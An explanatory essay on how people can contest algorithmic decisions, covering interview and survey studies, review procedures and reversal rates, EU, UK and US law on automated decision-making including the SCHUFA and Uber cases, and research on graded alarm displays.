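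Many of the examples below come from *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025). Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. After a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, a model would estimate the probability of an illegal rental, and a civil servant would decide whether to investigate. The city had not started using the system by January 2024, so the participants responded to an invented letter with their own name and address on it. The letter warned them about an illegal rental, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

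The person has to *discover* that there is a decision to contest. The letter makes this easy, but someone who applies for a job may get the same short rejection whether a recruiter or a program turned her down. Kyle Behm learned about his "red" score only because a friend told him. A pattern can be even harder to notice. In one of Pi and colleagues' cases, job seekers allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them, but the rejections were spread across many employers.

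*Explanation.* She can then ask why the system produced its result. The organisation may refuse, as Idaho did, or give an answer that doesn't help. Yurrita and colleagues showed participants a list of features that had raised the risk score, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5". One participant asked which rule they had broken and added, "Don't give me these numbers."

*Consideration.* Next she decides whether a challenge is worth the trouble. Participants considered whether they had broken the rules, how large the penalty was and what legal advice would cost. Some would have accepted the warning if the city had given good reasons for it. She may also have no legal right to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, points out that a person needs "standing", a recognised right to bring the appeal.

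A homeowner's position depends on what she can prove. If she has a rental licence, she can send a copy of it, but if she never rented out the house, she has to prove that she didn't. Participants began to question the system itself only when they imagined this second situation. A person without technical knowledge is also most likely to get stuck here, because she can't easily show that a model is wrong.

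*The system's reply.* Diakopoulos describes this stage as the system offering a justification for its output. In practice, the reply usually comes from officials, managers or lawyers, and it may not be a justification at all. Pi and colleagues found six kinds of response:

- denying responsibility
- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting who can bring a challenge, or where
- defending the algorithm as the right choice
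- keeping information secret
- making small or slow concessions

Workday argued that it only supplied software to employers, which would have left applicants to pursue each employer separately. A court rejected this argument. Air Canada said that its chatbot, which had misled a customer, was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". A reply like that can discourage customers from pursuing a complaint.

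*Resolution.* Someone finally decides who is right. Diakopoulos thinks AI systems can't and shouldn't decide disputes about themselves. Even a person who clearly wins may have to wait for a remedy. Idaho had still not fully replaced its formula when Pi and colleagues wrote about the case, 14 years after the dispute began. They conclude that the ability to enforce a result matters most once someone has won.

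### Designing a system that people can challenge

Alfrink and colleagues turned their review into a framework with five features of a contestable system. The table applies them to the loan case.

| Feature | Main users | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers | A second model, run by an outside body, checks the bank's decisions and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | Decision-makers, sometimes affected people | The officer corrects the applicant's income and runs the estimate again |
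| Explanations | Affected people, also decision-makers | The bank explains what led to the rejection and why it considers its rule justified |
| Requests for human review | Affected people and their representatives | The applicant asks a person with the necessary authority to decide again |
| Tools for scrutiny | Affected people and outside groups | A consumer organisation checks how the bank built and tested its model |

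The second model in the first row would reduce the applicant's work. If equally accurate models disagree about her, as in the eight-to-12 split described earlier, she would get a review even if she didn't know that such splits exist.

The framework also includes six practices for organisations: setting limits before building a system, letting affected people argue about its data and aims, testing it during development, monitoring it afterwards, teaching users what it can and can't do, and allowing outside oversight. Alfrink and colleagues call the second practice "agonistic", meaning that it treats conflict as normal and gives people a way to argue openly. They expect everyone to agree on the procedure for settling disagreements, but not on each decision.

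Of the 19 papers, 14 support human review and 13 support explanations, so most of this literature doesn't treat procedure and information as alternatives. But many of the papers propose untested measures, and Alfrink and colleagues didn't test their framework either. They also don't rank its features, so a bank could publish explanations and documentation, leave out the reviewer, and still say that it had adopted most of the features.

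Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate (2021) is a more formal framework for challenging and justifying algorithmic decisions. It builds on their distinction between an explanation, which helps someone understand a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons for considering it acceptable. Diakopoulos illustrates the distinction with a bank that rejects a loan applicant. The explanation is that her debts are too high for her income. The justification is that lending to her would violate the bank's responsible lending policy, which protects people from debts they can't afford. She can dispute the explanation by showing that her debts are lower, or the justification by arguing that a norm of fair lending should override the policy.

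Algocate relies on fully specified norms. This works well for a rule such as "reject applicants whose monthly debt payments are more than 40% of their income", because software can check whether the bank followed it and the applicant doesn't have to trust an official's impression. But "lend responsibly" is too vague to decide the case of an applicant at 41% who is about to start a better-paid job. Someone has to make that norm more exact before the software can apply it, and in doing so they settle much of what she wanted to dispute. If her complaint is that the 40% limit is unfair, checking the decision against that limit will confirm the rejection.

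*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, also concludes that people need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works in order to contest it. The study connects justifications with political debate as much as with individual complaints. This is a good reason to use tools like Algocate for disputes about whether an organisation followed its rules, and to leave disputes about the rules themselves to people.

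### What affected people ask for

All of Yurrita and colleagues' participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them. Their other needs depended on what they could do with the information. Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, and only those with experience of fairness in AI thought they could use details of its development to challenge a decision. This weakens the case for giving everyone as much technical information as possible.

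Their requests for help were more consistent. They generally preferred a human reviewer, partly because they expected a person to handle unclear situations better. Many wanted the reviewer to understand AI, and many asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who could ask questions for them. They agreed that correcting the system's mistakes shouldn't be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

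For her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed a small sample that varied usefully in AI literacy, with seven people each at low, medium and high levels. But all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and owned or had access to a home they could rent out. People who depend on public services may need much more help than this group asked for. A few participants also admitted that they wouldn't have read the information about the system if the interview hadn't required it.

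In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured preferences on a larger scale. Each of 1,919 job seekers in the United States chose between two imaginary hiring systems eight times. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to the chance that someone chooses a system.

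| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI screening or advice | 27.2 |
| Applicants can get a human review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

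Job seekers valued an explanation almost as much as an appeal. They wanted both, so the result gives little support to the view that people care only about information or only about procedure.

Wang and colleagues also tested why people want appeals. The value people placed on an appeal changed little with the system's error rate, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than three percentage points between the lowest and highest rates. If people valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the error rate was higher, because a system with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants as one with a 10% error rate. People may value an appeal partly because it treats them with respect.

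Another possible explanation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that people assumed a company with a bad screening system would also run a bad appeals process. Participants learned that a review was available and free, but not how often it succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that people want a right to appeal, but not that using it would change many outcomes.

The preference for human reviewers raises a different problem. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that affected people expect a person to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. A fair procedure needs reviewers who respond to new evidence, such as a payslip, and not to an applicant's confidence or charm.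 But an applicant may not mind if these sway the reviewer in her favour.

### Who manages to appeal

An appeals process can help the people who need it least. For example, the son of a retired lawyer has a better chance of winning an appeal than someone who works nights and struggles with official letters. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI, found that contributors saw contestability as protection for people with less power than the decision-maker. But according to an article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, contributors also acknowledged that people differ in their ability to contest a decision.

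The usual reply is to make appeals simpler and provide help. Alfrink and colleagues recommend clear and affordable channels, live conversations with decision-makers, and representatives who can act for affected people. An advocate who has handled 50 similar cases will know which document the bank needs and whether its reply makes sense. This should reduce the advantage of educated applicants, although someone still has to pay the advocate and applicants have to find out about her.

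It would be better to spare people from having to appeal where possible. One participant in the Amsterdam study suggested that the city contact owners before issuing a warning, discuss why the system had flagged them and check for a mistake. Huang and Grote similarly propose that a bank check its records with the applicant. Both approaches would shift work from the affected person to the organisation, which is less likely to lack time and knowledge.

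Yurrita and colleagues recognise that public bodies often lack the staff for human review. Their participants generally accepted automation in the first decision, partly because it might save public money, but insisted that a person be involved in the review. The savings could pay for that person, but may not be enough if the system makes so many mistakes that reviews take more time than the original decisions did.

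### Reviewers who repeat the first decision

*Designing for Contestation* asks whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision again. If the bank runs the same model on the same data, it will usually get the same result. A second run helps only if something changes, such as the applicant's income, the model or the rule that turns an estimate into a decision.

A person can do much the same thing. If the reviewer sees only the file and the 0.57 that the first officer saw, there is little reason to expect a different answer. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, and other research in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate. Human involvement is therefore a poor test of whether a review is fair.

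According to Diakopoulos, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman require that people who handle challenges have access to the reasons meant to justify the output and the authority to act on them. Alfrink and colleagues add that the reviewer must be able to consider more information than the system provided. In the loan case, the applicant should be able to submit her new job contract, and the reviewer should be able to approve the loan because of it. The bank could also have the reviewer decide before seeing the first result, much as Wachter and colleagues imagined a person deciding a contested case afresh.

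A more independent reviewer may make new mistakes. Alfrink and colleagues report Almada's proposal to compare how well human reviewers and the automated procedure perform. This is sensible, but the comparison needs a measure of correct decisions that doesn't come from either of them. A bank could track how many of the applicants approved by reviewers repay their loans, but it wouldn't learn whether applicants rejected by both the model and the reviewer would have repaid.

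### Challenging the system together

Correcting one decision may leave the cause of the error in place. Pi and colleagues describe a dispute in Arkansas over an algorithm that allocated hours of home care to people on Medicaid. Nearly half the recipients lost a substantial number of hours. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the system as a whole. For the plaintiffs, these challenges succeeded, but people who hadn't sued still had too little care. Arkansas eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and a public outcry.

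Participants in the Amsterdam study saw the same difficulty. They wanted to settle their own cases individually, but thought that challenging the system would be more feasible as a group. A group could compare cases, notice repeated errors and attract media attention. One participant hoped for a "small nerdy rebellion". Members with technical knowledge could also guide the others, which would partly make up for the differences in skill that are a problem in individual appeals.

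Organisations can make it easier for such groups to form. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing individual appeals, so that people can compare how an organisation treated them, and letting groups request explanations together. A bank would have to remove personal details before publishing appeals. It could also use successful appeals to find faults in its model.

Pi and colleagues conclude that a strong coalition can't make up for weak enforcement or the lack of an acceptable alternative. In 2020, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Pi and colleagues note that the harm was immediate, everyone knew who had caused it, and a cheap alternative was available. A campaign against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro also had organised support, but the authorities had already invested in the system and defended it on grounds of public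 safety.

Collective challenges also don't suit every complaint. If the bank has mistyped one woman's income, there may be no wider pattern and nobody else with the same complaint. She needs her file corrected this week, and a campaign that changes the lending model two years later will be of little use to her. A fair procedure therefore needs a quick way to correct individual mistakes as well as a way to challenge the system, and the people who correct mistakes should report recurring ones to those who handle the wider challenges.

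### What a reversal rate can show

It would be hard to judge a review procedure by how many decisions it reverses, even with complete figures from one organisation. Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had attracted enough attention to leave a public record, so their cases can't provide a general reversal rate.

Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applicants, 20 appeal, and the bank reverses 18 of those rejections. The reversal rate is 90%, but the total number of wrong rejections could be 18, if all the others were correct, or 900, if the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases. The reversal rate can't settle which, because people don't appeal at random. Those with strong evidence may be more likely to appeal, while others with equally strong evidence may not know that they can, or may not have the time.

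A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, either. The bank may give in because arguing would cost more than the loan, or to avoid a lawsuit that could expose its model. A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. If the bank reversed only two of the 20 rejections, its original decisions might have been good, or its reviewers might have just repeated them.

An independent check of people who didn't appeal would help estimate how many mistakes the appeals process misses. Suppose an outside reviewer examines a random sample of 100 of the 980 remaining rejections and finds five mistakes. This suggests about 49 mistakes among all 980, although the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 110. If the 18 reversals also corrected real mistakes, the bank wrongly rejected about 67 people, and its appeals process corrected only about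 a quarter of those mistakes despite a 90% reversal rate.

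## Whether the right to contest holds when a person makes the final decision

A rejected applicant's legal right to an appeal can depend on whether a person took part in the decision, which her letter doesn't mention. In the European Union, the strongest rights to contest a decision apply only when a machine makes it alone. If the bank's software rejected her with a score of 0.57 and no human involvement, she may be able to make the bank have a person review her case. If a loan officer saw the same score and clicked "decline", the bank can argue that those rights never arose because a person had already made the decision.

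Every decision support system has a person who makes the final decision, as the officer does here, so the bank's answer matters outside lending too. If the bank is right, an organisation can remove a person's right to contest a decision by having an employee sign off on it.

### What the officer's signature is worth

One view is that the officer is the safeguard. Software can't consider a job contract that nobody entered, but an officer can read it, notice that the file looks odd and answer for the result. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, relied on this idea when the authority fined Uber in August 2026. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," she said, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). There is also an argument from consistency. A bank that lends without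 a model owes rejected applicants no right to a second decision, and it is hard to see why an officer who uses his own judgement should owe them one because he also glanced at a score.

The opposing view is that a nominal review defeats the right. Suppose a bank officer has to review 240 files in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. He has to write a memo if he departs from the software's advice, but not if he follows it. He will probably decline almost everyone the software rejects. Compared with full automation, the applicant gets two minutes of his attention but loses the right to contest the result, and the bank avoids its legal duties by paying a few salaries.

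Both sides think human judgement protects people. They disagree about whether to presume that the officer exercised it, and therefore about who loses when nobody knows whether the officer did. Most officers presumably read their files, which supports the bank's position. But the bank controls the workload, the software and the records, and the applicant sees none of them.

The first view has another weakness, even if the officer is conscientious. He can spend 20 minutes on her file and still misread her income. His judgement protects her from the model's mistakes, but she needs someone else to check for his.

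### What Article 22 grants

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

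In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody has complained. A company may automate a significant decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

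A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same three rights. Other articles of the GDPR require the company to tell people that it uses automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a survey by the Dutch authority, as PPC Land reports, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

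Some rights in the GDPR apply whether or not a decision was automated. The applicant can ask for the personal data that the bank holds and have a wrong income corrected. But the correction doesn't in itself oblige the bank to decide again, so the rejection may stand.

Whether the right applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely", which Europe's data protection authorities addressed in guidelines in 2017. As Rijo (2026) describes them in *Explaining automated decision-making*, human involvement has to be meaningful, and a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. This leaves open how much judgement is enough, and the guidelines don't bind courts.

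### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as SCHUFA, after the private German credit agency whose scores were at issue. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

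If SCHUFA was right, OQ had nobody to ask how the score was calculated. The agency knew but claimed it had made no decision, and the lender that did make the decision generally wouldn't know.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It went through three conditions:

- *There must be a decision.* The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
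- *The decision must come solely from automated processing.* SCHUFA's software produced the score, so this was easy to establish.
- *The decision must significantly affect the person.* According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to decide about a contract. A narrower reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them and calling the score mere preparation.

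This matters for decision support because any human sign-off came after the automated score, which was the step that counted. A loan officer may well have signed OQ's refusal, but the score would still have been automated. The right to contest still applies when a person makes the final decision, if that person mostly follows the machine's output.

However, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores and didn't examine the banks' behaviour itself. It also set no figure above which a bank draws "strongly" on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of the 200 applicants whose scores fall below its threshold. That is 98%, which sounds like "almost all cases", but if an officer checked each file and found that those 196 applicants had serious unpaid debts, he might have refused them without any score. Agreement with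 a score is some evidence of reliance on it, but a court would also need to know what the officer did before he agreed.

The judgment also doesn't settle how far its reasoning extends to a bank that built its own model, like the one in the loan example. The Court of Justice stressed that three parties were involved and that the lender lacked the information OQ wanted. A bank with its own model has that information and can't blame another company. But the danger of evasion looks much the same, since the bank could also call its own score mere preparation.

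The court also did not find that SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. It left the German court to decide whether a provision of German law authorised the scoring and met the GDPR's conditions. The remedy may be awkward, because if the score is the decision, the obvious party to contest it with is the agency, which can correct a score but can't grant a loan. Someone in OQ's position might win against the agency and then have to apply to the lender again.

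### What the company has to explain

In the next important case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was insufficient, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor sufficiently explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

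According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed account of every step would be inadequate for the same reason.

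The word "actually" helps the person affected. A general leaflet about credit scoring wouldn't explain why a customer with a good score had failed a check for a €10 contract. If the company had to name the data it used in her case, she might discover that it had confused her with someone else.

The judgment also limits a company's ability to refuse access by claiming trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against hers and decides how much she may see. National law can't set a blanket rule denying her access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The procedure may be slow for a dispute over a phone contract, but the company no longer decides for itself what to keep private.

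Still, the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge an *automated* decision, so an applicant can't count on this right if an officer made a real decision and the score was one consideration among several. Even where the right applies, the company has some choice in which variation in the data it describes, and Huang and Grote showed that a true counterfactual may hide the error. The judgment in the Austrian case gave the customer a right to reasons, but not the phone contract she had wanted.

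Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22, for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

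The official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes two kinds of decision. When Uber's systems flagged possible fraud, they temporarily deactivated the driver's account. They also deactivated accounts for low customer ratings, temporarily, or permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

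According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, an Uber spokesperson said that the company's policies included human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute a suspension. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare, were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

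These arguments failed with the regulators because, as the French regulator CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) puts it, there was a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". If that is correct, a chance to dispute the suspension afterwards doesn't help Uber's case much, because the driver has already lost the income. Human intervention after the event is a safeguard for automated decisions that the GDPR permits, but it doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one.

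Uber's claim that suspensions were brief concerns a different condition, whether they affected drivers significantly. A day without work may matter far more to a full-time driver than to someone who drives on occasional weekends. Uber and the regulator disagree about what happened with permanent deactivations for low ratings.

A court may have to settle this. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board wrote that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and that no court had made a final decision. The amount of the fine could also change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

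The regulator found no person in Uber's process, so it didn't have to decide whether an employee who spent 30 seconds on each driver would have been enough human involvement. The Dutch authority had begun to address that question in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, so authority that exists only on paper would not be enough.

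### Where other laws draw the line

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The new text would make clear that a company can fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. PPC Land still described this as a proposal in August 2026, and in October Rijo described the existing article as the current law. The change would make full automation easier to justify. It might also reduce the incentive for nominal review, since a bank that could lawfully automate a decision would have less reason to pay an officer to sign it.

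The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under Articles 22A to 22D, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced from 5 February 2026, companies may automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data are involved. They must give people information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement", so the statute now addresses token review, which previously only guidance had warned against. Judging whether involvement was meaningful requires considering how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation, which could make the test clearer or weaker.

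California's rules define the person's role more exactly. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An officer who understands the 57% and could approve the loan, but never opens the rest of the file, would fail the second requirement. The duties apply from 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the state will enforce them.

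Another approach is to ask how much the software influenced the decision, whether or not a person made it. Colorado's 2024 law on AI did this by covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. The state is now writing rules for a later law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on the draft. Thornhill asks the state to require reasons specific to the decision, reviewers who can change the outcome, and records, made at the time, of what those reviewers considered. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve,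 she can question the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. Colorado had not adopted these proposals when Thornhill published the summary in November.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a review or to have the decision changed, so she would have to contest it through some other procedure.

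It is now less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Under the AI Act as adopted, most provisions, including Article 86, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay doesn't obviously apply to it. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before the rules for those systems apply.

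| Law | What triggers the rights | Explanation | Correction of data | Human review and power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | A solely automated decision, which can include a score that another company draws strongly on | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, whoever decides | Human intervention and a right to contest; the article doesn't list the reviewer's powers |
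| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, whoever decides | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | The system's logic and the outcome, on request | Yes, under the state's general privacy law | In some cases, an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, instead of a right to opt out |
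| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes it | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No separate right | None |

The table leaves out Colorado because its rules are unfinished. In the other four, the laws that offer human review require the person to show, or the company to admit, that the decision was more or less fully automated. The law that covers human decisions offers only an explanation. Together, these laws leave a gap for an applicant whose officer relied on the score without quite following it.

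Lawmakers could instead attach a right of review to every denial, whether or not a person assessed the application. The American rule on credit notices described earlier already covers every denial. With such a right of review, banks would have no legal reason to argue about whether the officer's involvement was meaningful, but they would have to pay for many more reviews.

### How to tell whether the officer really decided

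As long as the law depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved, someone has to be able to tell whether they were. Authority is the easiest part of this to check, but also the easiest to fake. A written policy can entitle a loan officer to approve any applicant, but this means little if his manager questions every loan he approves against the system's advice. Such conditions strongly affect how often officers override advice, and why.

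A low override rate is as hard to interpret as a low reversal rate on appeal, so a bank or regulator could learn more by giving officers test files. For example, an officer might review 40 invented applications that the software recommends rejecting, even though the payslips clearly show twice the income it used. An officer who approves 36 of them is making independent decisions, while one who approves only two is mostly following the software. The test can't show how the officer handled a particular applicant's file, but it would give a court better evidence than the bank's assurance that a person was involved.

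The logged time per file is useful mainly as evidence against the bank. If the log shows 40 seconds for a 30-page file, the officer almost certainly didn't read all of it. A log showing ten minutes is much weaker evidence that the officer did, because they may have spent most of that time on something else.

The officer also needs information that the model has not used. Without it, he can correct an obviously absurd result but will rarely have grounds to disagree with the score. The bank could ask the applicant for her side before he decides, so that he also sees her new job contract. The GDPR gives her a right to express her point of view only when the decision is automated, so a bank whose officers make the decisions has to choose to ask her.

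Recorded reasons are the most useful evidence for the applicant, since she can contest them. "Score below threshold" only repeats the software's output, but "Contract ends in March, no savings" could have come from reading her file, and she can answer it if her employer has extended the contract. Contestability makes a related distinction between the factors that produced a system's output and the institution's reasons for acting on it. The officer has to write his reasons before anyone complains, because otherwise he can search the file later for something to justify his decision. If the bank's software drafts the reasons, they are evidence about the software rather than about the officer's reasoning.

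The applicant can't obtain most of this evidence, since the logs, the test results and the officer's notes belong to the bank. She may have an argument under the GDPR, because the CJEU noted in SCHUFA that an organisation that processes personal data must be able to demonstrate that it does so lawfully. If courts apply that duty to the bank's claim that an officer made the decision, the claim will be hard to prove without a record of what he considered.

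## The case for graded displays

Much of the law on contesting decisions depends on whether a person like the loan officer used his own judgement, and what his screen shows can make that easier or harder. An officer who sees only "reject" can't tell how close a case was. Supporters of graded displays argue that he therefore spends his time badly.

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 40 rejected files. If every file reads "reject", he has no reason to treat them differently and can give each one 12 minutes. If the screen marks ten as borderline, he can spend four minutes on each of the other 30 and 36 minutes on each borderline case, long enough to read the payslips and phone an employer. The extra time goes to the applicants whose result is most likely to change.

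A recommendation also depends on a hidden judgement about which mistakes to accept. *Owning Decisions* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether decisions made with AI support still belong to the person making them, argues that any system that recommends an action must presuppose value judgements. A system that only describes the applicant leaves those judgements to the officer. The paper acknowledges that even a description isn't neutral. A bank that estimates repayment, for instance, has already decided that repayment is what matters.

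Supporters therefore claim both that levels help people decide better and that leaving out the verdict gives them more say. Either claim could be true without the other. Much of the evidence on better decisions comes from research on alarms.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Engineers usually set alarms in cockpits and control rooms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, so that real faults are rarely missed. Many of these alarms are false, so operators start to ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed grading alarms by likelihood as a remedy in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), the oldest direct test of the idea. Their alarm had four levels, from no signal to an urgent alarm, so operators could tell a probable fault from a possible one. People performed better with it than with a binary alarm, but only when they were busy,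 and the experiment had just four participants.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, ran a larger test with 44 master's students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, participants had five seconds to decide, based only on the alert, whether to click "repair". Meanwhile, they did subtraction problems to order chemicals. They gained 1.5 points for each correct order and lost two for each unnecessary repair or missed fault.

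The researchers randomly assigned participants to a system with two, three or four levels, counting the green "ok" light as a level. All three were equally good at detecting faults and gave 68 alerts each, but they divided those alerts differently. Participants practised on another 100 containers with feedback and then learned how often each kind of alert was right.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were real faults | Average number of repairs |
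|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Upper warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Lower warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With the binary alarm, participants ignored 30 of the 68 alerts and had no way of choosing which ones. With three levels, they responded to every alarm and to fewer than a quarter of the warnings. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four.

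The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults, which are the more dangerous mistake in a real plant. The extra levels also didn't help participants complete more orders, although an earlier experiment with the same simulation had found that they did.

### How much another level can add

Wiczorek and colleagues did not report the best policy for a participant with the binary alarm, but it can be calculated from the table. About 29 of the 68 alerts were real faults. The participant has to treat all 68 alike, so she can either repair every flagged container and make 39 unnecessary repairs, or ignore every alert and miss 29 faults. Both mistakes carry the same penalty, so her best policy is to ignore the alarm.

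With three levels, she should repair after all 16 alarms, two of which are false, and ignore the 52 warnings, 15 of which are real. That makes 17 errors. With four levels, she should still repair after every alarm, which gives two errors, and ignore the lower warnings, which gives six. Half of the upper warnings are real, so she makes nine errors whether she repairs after all of them or ignores them all. The total is still 17, so the fourth level doesn't reduce errors for someone who responds perfectly.

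The fourth level didn't improve the best policy, but it made that policy easier to find, which helped the students because they didn't respond perfectly. They couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a level, so the average numbers of repairs in the table imply about 35 errors with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. With three levels, they responded to 12 warnings that they should have ignored, which caused about five extra errors. With four levels, nearly all of those responses were to the upper warnings, where they did no harm.

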